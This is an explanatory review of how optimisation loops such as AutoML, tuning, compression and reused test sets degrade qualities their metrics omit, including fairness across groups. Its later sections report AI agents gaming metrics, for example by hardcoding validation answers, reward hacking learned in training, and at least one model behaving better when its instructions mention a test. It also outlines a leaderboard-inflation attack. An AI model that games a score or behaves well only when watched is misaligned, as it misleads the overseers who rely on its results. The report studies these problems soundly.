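| Wrong labels | 13 | 0 / 3 / 10 | 4 / 2 / 7 |
| Total | 102 | 49 / 31 / 22 | 25 / 37 / 40 |

When cleaning raised accuracy, equal opportunity got worse more than twice as often as it got better, while predictive parity improved more often than it worsened. So a loop that kept the cleaning methods that raised accuracy would often have hurt deserving applicants from disadvantaged groups, even though a lender looking at predictive parity might have seen an improvement. But equal opportunity got worse about as often when cleaning lowered accuracy, in 55 of 109 cases, so selecting for accuracy did not cause the harm.

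These counts show the direction of each change but not its size, and many of the cases share the same data. The results also depend on how the groups are defined. When the researchers compared white men with Black women, or older men with younger women, filling in missing values improved predictive parity in 52% of cases and worsened it in 6%.

The 2024 figures are more reliable than those in the 2023 conference version because the researchers fixed a bug in the benchmark software that sometimes attached results to the wrong cleaning method. Some findings changed a great deal. Repairing labels improved accuracy in more than 90% of cases in the 2023 version, but in 62% in the 2024 version. In both versions, however, fairness got worse about twice as often as it got better.

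The harm was usually avoidable. In 37 of 40 combinations of dataset, group, error type and fairness measure, at least one cleaning method did not make fairness worse. But developers usually choose cleaning methods and hyperparameters by accuracy, as Guha and colleagues point out, so nothing directs the search towards methods that avoid the harm.

### Direct tests are rare

The most direct test would be to measure the gaps between groups in a starting model, run a search that optimises only for accuracy, and measure the gaps again. Few studies from 2025 or 2026 do anything close to this, perhaps partly because fairness researchers often hold the training set-up constant. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) criticises earlier work for this and finds that choices such as the optimiser (the procedure that updates a model's weights) consistently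 affect the balance between fairness and performance.

*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) is the closest test. It studies a training method that adds random noise to protect the privacy of people in the data. Earlier research had found that this method could reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. The paper compares tuning hyperparameters for the private method with reusing the ones that worked best for ordinary training. Tuning for the private method generally gave higher accuracy and more predictable gaps between groups, but it did not reliably make the gaps as small as those of a tuned ordinary model. On the COMPAS data, settings with wider gaps generally had lower overall accuracy, so a search for accuracy would tend to narrow the gap there, the opposite of what happens in the worked example.

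Other studies compare two searches instead of the start and end of one. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) used artificial data designed so that, as in the worked example, the best model on average was not the best for the worst-off group. With 26,000 training examples, tuning for the average gave a better average, and tuning for the worst-off group gave that group a better result. With only 260 examples, the worst-off group's score was so noisy that tuning for the average was often more reliable.

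*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) reports a similarly surprising result in a test with many groups. Choosing hyperparameters by ordinary accuracy gave the worst-off group slightly better results than choosing them by that group's own accuracy. Ignoring the groups during a search is therefore not always worse for them, particularly when each has few examples.

Comparing two finished searches also does not show whether searching makes bias worse. *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML* (2026) found that average fairness was 14.5% better when the search included fairness measures than when it used only performance measures. The performance-only search therefore missed fairer models, but it may still have ended with a fairer model than it started with.

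### What AutoML tools show their users

AutoML users could check for such changes if the software reported results for each group. Without those results, the user in the worked example would see only the overall score rise from 79.5% to 81.0%.

In *Democratise with Care*, Narayanan (2023) checked four commercial tools designed for people with little technical training: RapidMiner, H2O, DataRobot and Dataiku. He used each one to predict credit defaults from a Portuguese bank's customer data. Only Dataiku let users evaluate a finished model with fairness measures, including demographic parity and equalised odds. RapidMiner could highlight sensitive features, but none of the tools had functions for building a fairer model or prompted users to state the model's purpose.

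Narayanan (2025) found similar problems in a later audit, *Designing for Ethical AI*, which tested eight tools on hiring data. Four had a graphical interface and four were used through code. Very few had a dashboard showing differences between groups, and the code-based tools often left users to calculate the differences themselves or install other software.

Paid products may offer more than these audits suggest. Narayanan chose the graphical tools partly because they had free or research versions, and neither audit tested the cloud services from Google, Amazon, IBM or Microsoft. The 2025 thesis lists DataRobot, IBM and Google among the companies adding features such as bias detection, although the 2023 audit found no fairness measures in DataRobot.

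Even with a good dashboard, a user can miss a gradual decline. In the worked example, the accuracy for group B is measured on only 100 people, so it would typically be off by about four points through chance. A user comparing each version with the one before might dismiss a six-point fall as noise. Comparing the latest version with the original would show a fall of 30 points, far too large to be due to chance.

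## What happens to the qualities the metric leaves out?

The effect on a quality the metric leaves out depends on how that quality relates to the ones the loop measures. If raising the score uses up something the missing quality also needs, such as memory or training time, the loop will tend to make that quality worse. If the missing quality is unrelated to the measured ones, it may get better or worse by chance. If they tend to improve together, the loop improves both.

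### When qualities compete

Suppose a company has 12 units of computing power to divide among the speed, accuracy and reliability of a voice assistant. The assistant's true value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit spent on the same quality adds less than the one before. The best division is four units each, which gives a value of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

Suppose a loop's metric counts speed and accuracy but leaves out reliability. Starting from the even split, the loop can raise the metric by taking units from reliability, and it ends with 6 units each for speed and accuracy and none for reliability. The metric rises from 4 to 4.9, while the true value falls from 6 to 4.9.

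With square roots, an assistant with no reliability still has some value. Logarithms suit an essential quality, because a number's logarithm falls without limit as the number approaches zero. The table shows both versions as the loop moves units away from reliability.

| Units left for reliability | Metric, square roots | True value, square roots | Metric, logarithms | True value, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
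| 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 0.1 | 4.88 | 5.19 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| 0.01 | 4.90 | 5.00 | 3.58 | −1.02 |
| Approaching 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 | 3.58 | Falls without limit |

When the true value depends on the logarithm of reliability, the most damaging steps barely change the metric. Cutting reliability from 0.1 to 0.01 units raises the metric by about 0.015 but lowers the true value by 2.3.

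*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the metric covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a measured one, which would improve the score, so the state would not be final.

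The lowest possible value may be tolerable, as it is in the square-root version. The second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. Let $U(s)$ be the true value of a state $s$, and let $C(s) \le 0$ mean that the state is physically possible. The condition is that for every level of value $u$, the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, if someone pushes any attribute far enough in either direction, the result is either impossible or bad. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, then full optimisation of the metric takes the true value below any level one cares to name. Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy the condition.

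The harm may not show at first, because early optimisation can bring a real improvement. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a recommendation system should produce advertising revenue, meaningful engagement, varied content and community well-being, but its metric counts only the first two. The true value rises for a while and then falls. The voice assistant would follow the same course if it started with 2 units for speed, 2 for accuracy and 8 for reliability. Its true value would rise from 5.7 to 6 as the loop approached the even split, then drop to 4.9.

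The theorems describe an optimiser that can make any physically possible trade and continues until the score cannot improve. Many real loops are more limited. A tuner restricted to 14 hyperparameters may have no setting that reduces reliability, and a loop with a fixed budget may stop before it does much damage. If the starting design has obvious waste, there is also room to improve every quality at once. An agent that can rewrite code can make more trades, so the theorems fit it better, but they still don't specify how soon the harm begins.

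Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the loss. The first is to make the optimiser hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in a suitable metric is then a real gain, but this is hard to enforce when nobody has listed the attributes. The second is for a person to keep revising the metric to include whatever matters most at the time. By the time the voice assistant reaches a split of 5, 5 and 2, another unit would add more value if spent on reliability than on speed, so the person would add reliability to the metric. Small steps are then sure to help, provided that the optimiser never sacrifices an attribute without using the freed resources.

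### The same problem in paid work

Economists had already reached a similar conclusion about employees. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output. One of their examples was a debate about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to teach what the tests covered. Factory workers paid per item may similarly sacrifice quality or mistreat the machines.

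Their formal example is a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or care with details. Suppose the job is worthless without those unmeasured qualities, and the contractor has limited attention to divide between them and speed. Any bonus for finishing on time will lead the contractor to put all of that attention into speed. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

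The argument can reverse when the tasks support each other. For a teacher who doesn't mind risk and does some of both kinds of teaching, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus simplifies to:

$$\text{bonus} = B_1 + B_2\,\frac{dt_2}{dt_1}$$

Here $B_1$ is the value of an extra hour of the measured task, $B_2$ is the value of an extra hour of the unmeasured one, and the fraction is how much time the teacher adds to the unmeasured task for each extra hour of the measured one. The best bonus for the measured task is therefore larger when extra time on it leads the teacher to spend more time on the unmeasured one. Suppose an hour of basic skills is worth 10 and an hour of creative thinking is worth 8. If each extra hour of basic skills displaces half an hour of creative thinking, the best bonus is 10 − 4 = 6. If it makes creative thinking easier to teach, so that the teacher adds half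 an hour, the best bonus is 10 + 4 = 14.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of removing the bonus does not carry over well to optimisation loops. In their model, people do some useful work without a bonus because they enjoy working up to a point. A loop cannot choose between candidates without a metric. The nearest equivalents to removing the bonus are searching less and restricting what the loop may change.

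### When the score does not depend on the missing quality

A quality can also be lost when keeping it would not lower the score. If two candidates have the same score and only one works well for a minority, nothing in the score makes the loop select that one. Such cases are common because of model multiplicity, which *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) defines using a 2022 paper by Black, Raghavan and Barocas.

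*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and $D$ is the number of days they remain infectious. Early case counts determine only the difference between these two terms. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits both a disease with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and one with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. At the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and less than 5% in the second. A loop that scored both on early data would give them equal scores, and its choice between them would depend on something arbitrary, such as where the search started.

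Large neural networks that score almost the same on a standard test can differ much more on qualities the test leaves out. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

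Some of the differences affected particular groups. 100 versions of a language model, trained to work out whom a pronoun refers to, all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. But when they were tested for stereotypes with sentences about people's jobs, the correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Similarly, 1,000 models that predicted eye pressure from genetic data did about equally well on British patients, but their results varied much more on other patients. The correlation between a model's scores on the two groups was only 0.135.

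The evidence on skin colour is weaker. Ten versions of a model that identifies skin conditions seemed to vary more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. Chance could explain the variation in three of the four types tested. The fourth gave a p-value of 0.03, which is not strong evidence when it is the lowest of four.

Raising the metric can also improve qualities it leaves out. D'Amour and colleagues tested BiT, a larger classifier trained on far more images. It scored 86.2% on ordinary images and 55.5% on pixelated ones, where ResNet-50 scored 19.7%. A loop that switched from ResNet-50 to BiT to raise accuracy on ordinary images would also have gained much more resilience to pixelation. But across copies of BiT, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on low-contrast images, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones. So the metric can be a good guide to these other qualities when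 candidates' scores are far apart, but useless when the scores are nearly equal, as they often are late in a search.

Multiplicity also makes decisions about individuals harder to defend. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) cites Black and colleagues on US credit law, which requires lenders to justify their decisions. If an equally accurate model would have approved a loan, the bank may struggle to explain why it used the one that refused it. Developers can also use multiplicity to look for fairer models. However, *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit of retraining with new random seeds varied widely between credit and housing datasets.

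### What compression removes

Developers compress models to run them on phones or to save money. Pruning deletes the weights that seem to matter least, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits. Developers usually judge the compressed model by its average accuracy, so compression is a good test of what an average can leave out. Pruning also forces everything the model has learned to share fewer weights.

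Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, pruned classifiers that sort images into 1,000 object classes. Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6%, but the effect was uneven across classes. Relative to the average, accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount in 637 classes, and the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

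Milder compression did much less harm. At the study's 5% significance threshold, about 50 classes would appear to change by chance. Removing 30% of the weights changed 68 classes, and three kinds of quantisation changed between 58 and 144. On a simpler task with ten classes, pruning never changed more than two, perhaps because the network still had more weights than it needed. Some of the lost accuracy may not matter, because people who examined the images most affected by pruning judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of them, compared with 9% of other images.

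In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) looked for the same effect on groups of people. Their model decided whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond hair. Removing 95% of its weights lowered its accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. But the rate at which it wrongly called men blond rose by 50%, compared with 6% for women. Only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men, compared with 14% for blond women.

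Those percentages are relative increases, and the original rates were low. The table converts the published results into actual error rates before and after pruning.

| Group | All errors | Non-blond people called blond | Blond people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.4% → 3.0% | 0.9% → 1.4% | 63% → 68% |
| Women | 7.2% → 8.9% | 4.1% → 4.4% | 19% → 27% |
| Younger men | 2.3% → 2.5% | 0.8% → 0.9% | 60% → 66% |
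| Older men | 2.5% → 3.7% | 1.1% → 2.3% | 67% → 72% |

The results by sex are mixed. Pruning raised total errors by about a quarter for both men and women. The share of blond people the model missed rose by eight percentage points for women and five for men, though the model already missed most blond men before pruning. The results by age are clearer. Total errors rose by about half for older men but by only 8% for younger men, a difference that the average hides.

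*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) offers an explanation based on the decision boundary, the line where the model switches from one answer to the other. Groups whose cases lie far from this line typically lose less accuracy from pruning than groups whose cases lie close to it, presumably because a small shift in the line doesn't change the answers for distant cases.

Recent work on speech recognition also finds that pruning can widen gaps between groups of speakers. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) compared ways of shrinking OpenAI's Whisper, which turns speech into text. One pruning method, which removed half of the weights, more than doubled a measure of the gap between Black and Asian speakers. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, mostly narrowed the gap between accents. The effect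 of quantisation fell between those of pruning and distillation. According to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), two direct comparisons on language models also found pruning riskier than quantisation.

In language models, quantisation seems to reshuffle bias more than increase it. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantised versions. On some tests, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even though the average bias score did not change significantly. Where the average did change, it was about as likely to improve as to worsen. Bias rose by up to 18.6% for some groups and fell by up to 14.1% for others. Answers the original model was unsure about were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. This looks more like chance than competition, because small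 disturbances change answers that were nearly tied.

How researchers measure bias also affects what they find. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that quantisation widened the differences between groups in the text that models wrote. But quantisation changed the probability of a "yes" answer similarly for every group and had little effect on which group was most likely to get one.

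Compression does not always do the most damage to knowledge of rare things, either. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models with 11 compression methods. On the main test of factual knowledge, the models kept a larger share of what they had known about obscure subjects than about famous ones, though they still knew more about the famous ones. A second test showed a less consistent pattern. Some of a model's few correct answers about obscure subjects may be lucky guesses, which compression would not necessarily spoil.

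Wu and colleagues also found opposite changes that cancelled out. One quantised model chose stereotypical answers about 6 percentage points more often in sentences about men and 4 points less often in sentences about women, so its overall score barely changed. Even under mild compression, models gave wrong answers to 22% to 35% of the factual questions they had previously answered correctly. Their average accuracy hid much of this loss because they also correctly answered some questions they had previously got wrong.

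## Why does a score mean less the harder it is optimised?

A loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidate selects for good luck as well as good performance, and the more candidates it tries, the more luck is likely to have raised the best score. This happens even if the data is unbiased and the metric measures exactly what the operator wants. The effect is usually small when there is plenty of validation data, but it can be large for a small dataset or a small group of people.

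### The luck of the winner

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in the long run, and a loop tests it on 1,000 validation examples. Those examples may happen to be slightly easier or harder for it than usual. The standard error gives the typical size of this chance variation, where $p$ is the true accuracy and $n$ the number of examples:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.013$$

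So the model's score will typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points.

Suppose the loop tests 100 candidates that are each right exactly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their scores will follow a bell curve around 80%. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard errors above the centre, so the winner will score about 83.2%, and the loop will report a gain of 3.2 points even though no candidate is better than the others.

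The table shows the winner's average score in other cases. Every candidate's true accuracy is still 80%.

| Validation data | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | 81.9% | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| 10,000 examples | 80.6% | 81.0% | 81.3% |
| 1,000 examples, candidates' mistakes correlated at 0.6 | 81.2% | 82.0% | 82.6% |
| 50 examples | 88% | 93% | 96% |

Ten times as much data cuts the false gain by about two-thirds, while ten times as many candidates increases it much more slowly.

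The third row is more realistic than the first, because the candidates in a loop are often variants of one another. If they all find the same examples easy, they all score higher and none gains an advantage. A correlation of $\rho$ between their mistakes multiplies the false gain by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.6. Models from a large hyperparameter search on another image collection were also very similar.

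The last row shows why small groups are a problem. With 50 people, the standard error is 5.7 points. If a loop chose among 100 equal candidates by their accuracy for that group alone, the winner would appear to be 93% accurate. If it instead chose by overall accuracy on 1,000 people, including those 50, the group's score would be only 3.2 points too high on average. But the score would still vary by more than five points through chance, enough to hide a real loss of that size.

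In practice, some candidates are better than others. Suppose their true accuracies also vary around 80%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The best of 100 would then score 84.5%, but its true accuracy would be about 82.2%. The best of 1,000 would score 85.8%, with a true accuracy of about 82.9%. The longer search finds a better model, but the score overstates the model's accuracy by about 2.9 points rather than 2.3.

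### Overtuning

In any one search, however, a new winner can be worse than the candidate it replaces. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning and define it as:

$$\text{overtuning}_t = \text{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{t' \le t}\ \text{test}(\lambda^*_{t'})$$

Here $\lambda^*_t$ is the setting with the best validation score after $t$ trials, and $\text{test}$ is a setting's true error, which researchers estimate on held-out data. The formula compares the true error of the currently selected setting with the lowest true error of any setting selected so far.

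Suppose a search starts with a model whose true error is 20%, reaches 15% and ends at 16%. The overtuning is the one percentage point lost since the best model. To compare different searches, Schneider and colleagues divide this by the search's largest improvement, five points, which gives a relative overtuning of 0.2. If the search had ended at 21%, it would be 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2. They call anything above 1 severe, because the search has then returned a worse model than the one it started with.

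A gap between validation and test error is not enough to show overtuning. Suppose one setting has a validation error of 30% and a test error of 40%, and the next has 20% and 35%. The gap grows from 10 points to 15, but switching is still the right choice because test error falls.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs (FCNet, LCBench, WDTB, TabZilla, TabRepo, reshuffling and PD1) to find out how common overtuning is. In each, the original researchers had tried settings at random or from a fixed grid and recorded both validation and test results. About 60% of the runs had no overtuning. Relative overtuning was below 0.1 in 70% of runs, and about 10% had severe overtuning. FCNet had almost no overtuning, while more than half the runs in TabRepo and reshuffling had some, and more than 15% had severe overtuning.

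These percentages leave out about 38.5% of all runs, in which no winner improved on the starting model's test score by at least 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The relative measure divides by that improvement, so it becomes unstable when the improvement is tiny and undefined when it is zero. Some of the excluded runs may have been harmless, with no improvement to find. Others may have started with the best model and replaced it with worse ones, which is also overtuning. The 10% figure therefore doesn't measure how often tuning makes a model worse across all searches.

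The runs in the reshuffling collection differ systematically in their conditions, so comparing them shows what affects the risk of overtuning. Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 of these runs, each of which tried 500 settings. Having 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as for a simple linear model. The risk rose with the number of trials but levelled off late in the search.

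Better use of the same data also helped. Cross-validation, as in the AutoML formula at the start, divides the data into several parts and checks the model on each in turn. Repeating five-part cross-validation five times cut the odds of overtuning by almost 40% compared with a single split and made the remaining overtuning less severe, but it requires the loop to train each candidate 25 times.

Overtuning was slightly more common with log loss, which scores a model's predicted probabilities instead of its final answers, than with accuracy, but it was less than half as large when it occurred. It was also slightly more common but smaller with Bayesian optimisation than with random search.

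Other remedies were less reliable. Stopping the search early helped only a little, perhaps because it can also prevent the loop from finding better settings. Drawing a new validation split for each candidate reduced overtuning when the loop used a single split and scored by AUC, but slightly increased it overall. Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier study in which setting aside extra data for the final selection made models worse because it left less data for the search.

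Some overtuning can be acceptable if the search still finds a better model. In one of their examples, a search that tries a single setting has no overtuning and a test error of 35%. A search that tries ten settings ends with a model whose error is 22%, even though it had already found one with an error of 20%, so its overtuning is two points.

People can also overtune without realising that they are tuning. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that users often try several ways of preparing their data, such as different methods of filling in missing values, and keep whichever works best. This is also tuning, but users may not report it or allow for it when they evaluate the model, so they risk overstating its performance.

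### Why reused test sets have held up

Two large studies found little sign that the public tests researchers have reused for years have become useless, though the risks of selecting by score suggest they should have.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but their ranking stayed almost the same. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, so the newer models lost less accuracy than the older ones. They should have lost more if years of tuning had mainly exploited chance features of the old tests.

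The new images were probably harder. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the ImageNet test, all correctly labelled, that differed in how readily people had matched the images to their labels. Average accuracy varied by about 14 points between versions. The study can't rule out that reusing the test had inflated every model's score above its true accuracy by about the same amount, because that would leave the models' ranking unchanged.

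*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of harder images by studying 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their public score after each submission, but the private scores decide the winner. The two scores matched closely, even in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions. Any overfitting among the top submissions usually amounted to less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions were competitions with very small test sets or with public and private parts that differed systematically.

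These findings are compatible with Schneider's, partly because the amounts of data differ so much. With 500 examples and a single split, a loop might have 100 for validation, giving a standard error of about four points. The ImageNet test that researchers reused has 50,000 images, which reduces the standard error to about 0.2 points. Accuracy rose from 56% to 83% between the early and the best neural networks tested, and luck can't account for much of a gain that large. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, though the score for a minority of 50 people in such a test set would still be very unreliable.

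The studies also measure different things. Relative overtuning measures how much of its own progress a search lost, while the Kaggle comparison measures how far public scores were from private ones. If a search gains 0.2 points and then loses them, its relative overtuning is 1, but the loss would barely show in a comparison of public and private scores.

### Limiting what each score reveals

The calculation for the best of 100 assumes that the candidates don't depend on earlier scores. A loop that learns from its scores could inflate them much more. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that works without knowledge of the task. A competitor submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and then submits the majority answer from those lists for each example.

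With 4,000 examples, the best of 400 random lists would score about 52%, while the majority answers would score about 57%. Both would be right half the time on new examples. In general, the error from picking the best of $k$ fixed candidates grows as $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, while the error from this kind of attack grows much faster, as $\sqrt{k/n}$.

An honest analyst can also end up with an inflated score. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 features unrelated to the labels. They picked 500 that happened to correlate with the labels in both the training data and the data set aside for checking, then combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the checking data, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new data.

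Their remedy, the reusable holdout, keeps the analyst from seeing the checking data directly. For each candidate, it compares the scores on the training data and the checking data. If they are close, it returns the training score, which the analyst already knows. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the checking score with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering altogether. Suppose the threshold is four points. A candidate that scores 85% in training and 83% in checking gets the answer 85%, while one that scores 95% in training and 83% in checking might get 83.4%.

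Dwork and colleagues proved that this method allows an enormous number of queries, as long as few of them overfit. In the experiment with meaningless features, it prevented overfitting to the checking data. But the answers can be off by about the threshold, which is too imprecise for a loop that needs to detect gains of a tenth of a point. Models that memorise their training data would also quickly reach the limit on overfitting queries, because their training scores are almost always too high.

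Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simpler method for competitions. It publishes a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best, so competitors don't see small chance differences that they could exploit. With scores between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.01, a competitor can get only about 100 published improvements, however many entries they submit. For $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, the worst-case error scales as $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, so it rises very slowly with $k$.

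One version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically by comparing two candidate models example by example, so a smaller gain can count as real when the models are similar. If two models with 80% accuracy make independent mistakes on 1,000 examples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.8 points. If they differ on only 5% of the examples, with one model right and the other wrong, the standard error is about 0.7 points.

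In a simulation of the attack with 4,000 labels, the Ladder's scores stayed close to the truth while Kaggle's ordinary method gave increasingly inflated scores. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle. It is weaker if one person uses several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the data needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

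A loop that keeps only improvements works a little like the Ladder, and Blum and Hardt suggest this may explain why reusing a test often does little harm. But unlike the Ladder, Karpathy's autoresearch loop doesn't require improvements to exceed a margin, and its agent also sees the scores of failed experiments. If the AutoScientists agents had required a margin equal to the noise between random seeds, they would have rejected the tiny improvement they kept.

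### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Luck is only one reason a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can occur at once.

**Regressional failure** is the selection effect. The metric equals the goal plus random error:

$$M = G + \text{noise}$$

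Choosing a high $M$ therefore favours both a high $G$ and lucky noise. In the example of picking the best of 100 equal models, the noise comes from the limited validation data. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of problem probably the easiest to overcome, because statistics can correct for it. When true accuracy and chance vary equally, as in the earlier example, the correction is to halve the winner's apparent gain.

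The harm from noise depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect is weak when the noise follows a bell curve, as it roughly does for accuracy on a large validation set. If very large errors are common enough compared with very good candidates, the highest scores can go to candidates that are worse for the real goal. This might happen with a metric that occasionally gives an almost perfect score because of a bug.

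**Extremal failure** occurs when the search reaches candidates unlike those on which the metric was reliable. Suppose a loop trains each model for five minutes, and among ordinary models, the best after five minutes are also the best after a week. The loop might then find a tiny model that learns very quickly but soon stops improving, so it beats the ordinary models after five minutes but loses to them after a week. Testing it on new text after five minutes would not expose the problem, but training it for longer would.

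**Causal failure** occurs when the metric and the goal are correlated but raising the metric does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a language model whose longer answers tend to be better because they contain more information. A metric learned from such answers, such as a reward model that stands in for human approval, may give credit for length itself. If it does, tuning the language model to score higher produces longer answers that are no better. A developer could check for this by padding some answers without adding information and seeing whether their scores rise.

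**Adversarial failure** requires a person or system with a different goal from the person who chose the metric. For example, a Kaggle competitor might submit random answers to climb the rankings when the organiser wants a good model. Similarly, an AI agent rewarded for its score can write the test answers into its program. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this kind of failure as unlikely in its own experiments because the models were not capable enough to manipulate the metric, but warns that later ones might be. More validation data makes it less likely that a model will win by luck, but it won't stop an agent that can read the answers from using them.

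## Do AI agents game the metric when they run the loop?

AI agents often game the metric when a task makes it easy. In tests published in 2026, the rate ranged from zero for some agents to more than 80% of runs on one especially tempting task. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less in the latest independent comparison, although at least one of them behaves better when its instructions mention a test.

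### What an agent can do that a tuner cannot

An agent that writes code can add a line such as "if this is question 17, answer yes" to the program. A classical tuner can't, because it can only choose among the settings its operator has listed. It may pick a setting that scores well by chance, or one that works badly for a minority, but no combination of learning rate and tree depth amounts to a rule for answering one specific question.

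Suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 validation examples. A tuner that picks the best of 100 equally good candidates raises the validation score by about three percentage points through luck. An agent that finds the correct answers to 50 of the failed examples can write them into the program and raise the score from 80% to 85%. With all 200 answers, the score would reach 100%, but the program would still be right only 80% of the time on new data.

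Training may also teach agents to look for such openings. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. According to the US standards agency NIST, developers who train models this way on software tasks have begun to encounter reward hacking, and evaluators need to consider that a model may have learned it in training.

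But an agent can also notice a loophole and leave it alone, which a tuner can't do. If many validation examples are near copies of training examples, an AutoML system will probably choose a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the answer of the most similar training example, because it scores best. The result is as misleading as if the system had cheated. Whether agents make the problem worse therefore depends on what they do when they find a loophole.

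### An experiment with recitation transcripts

Askarbekuly and colleagues tested this on a real app that helps people memorise the Quran. Users record themselves reciting, and commercial software turns the recording into text. The agents had to write a program that works out which verses the person recited and splits the transcript by verse. The program also had to reject recordings that were not recitations. The transcripts contained recognition errors, and users sometimes repeated themselves or started again. The dataset had 258 recordings, four of which were not recitations.

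The metric added up three kinds of error, so lower was better:

$$\text{score} = E_{\text{detect}} + E_{\text{split}} + E_{\text{reject}}$$

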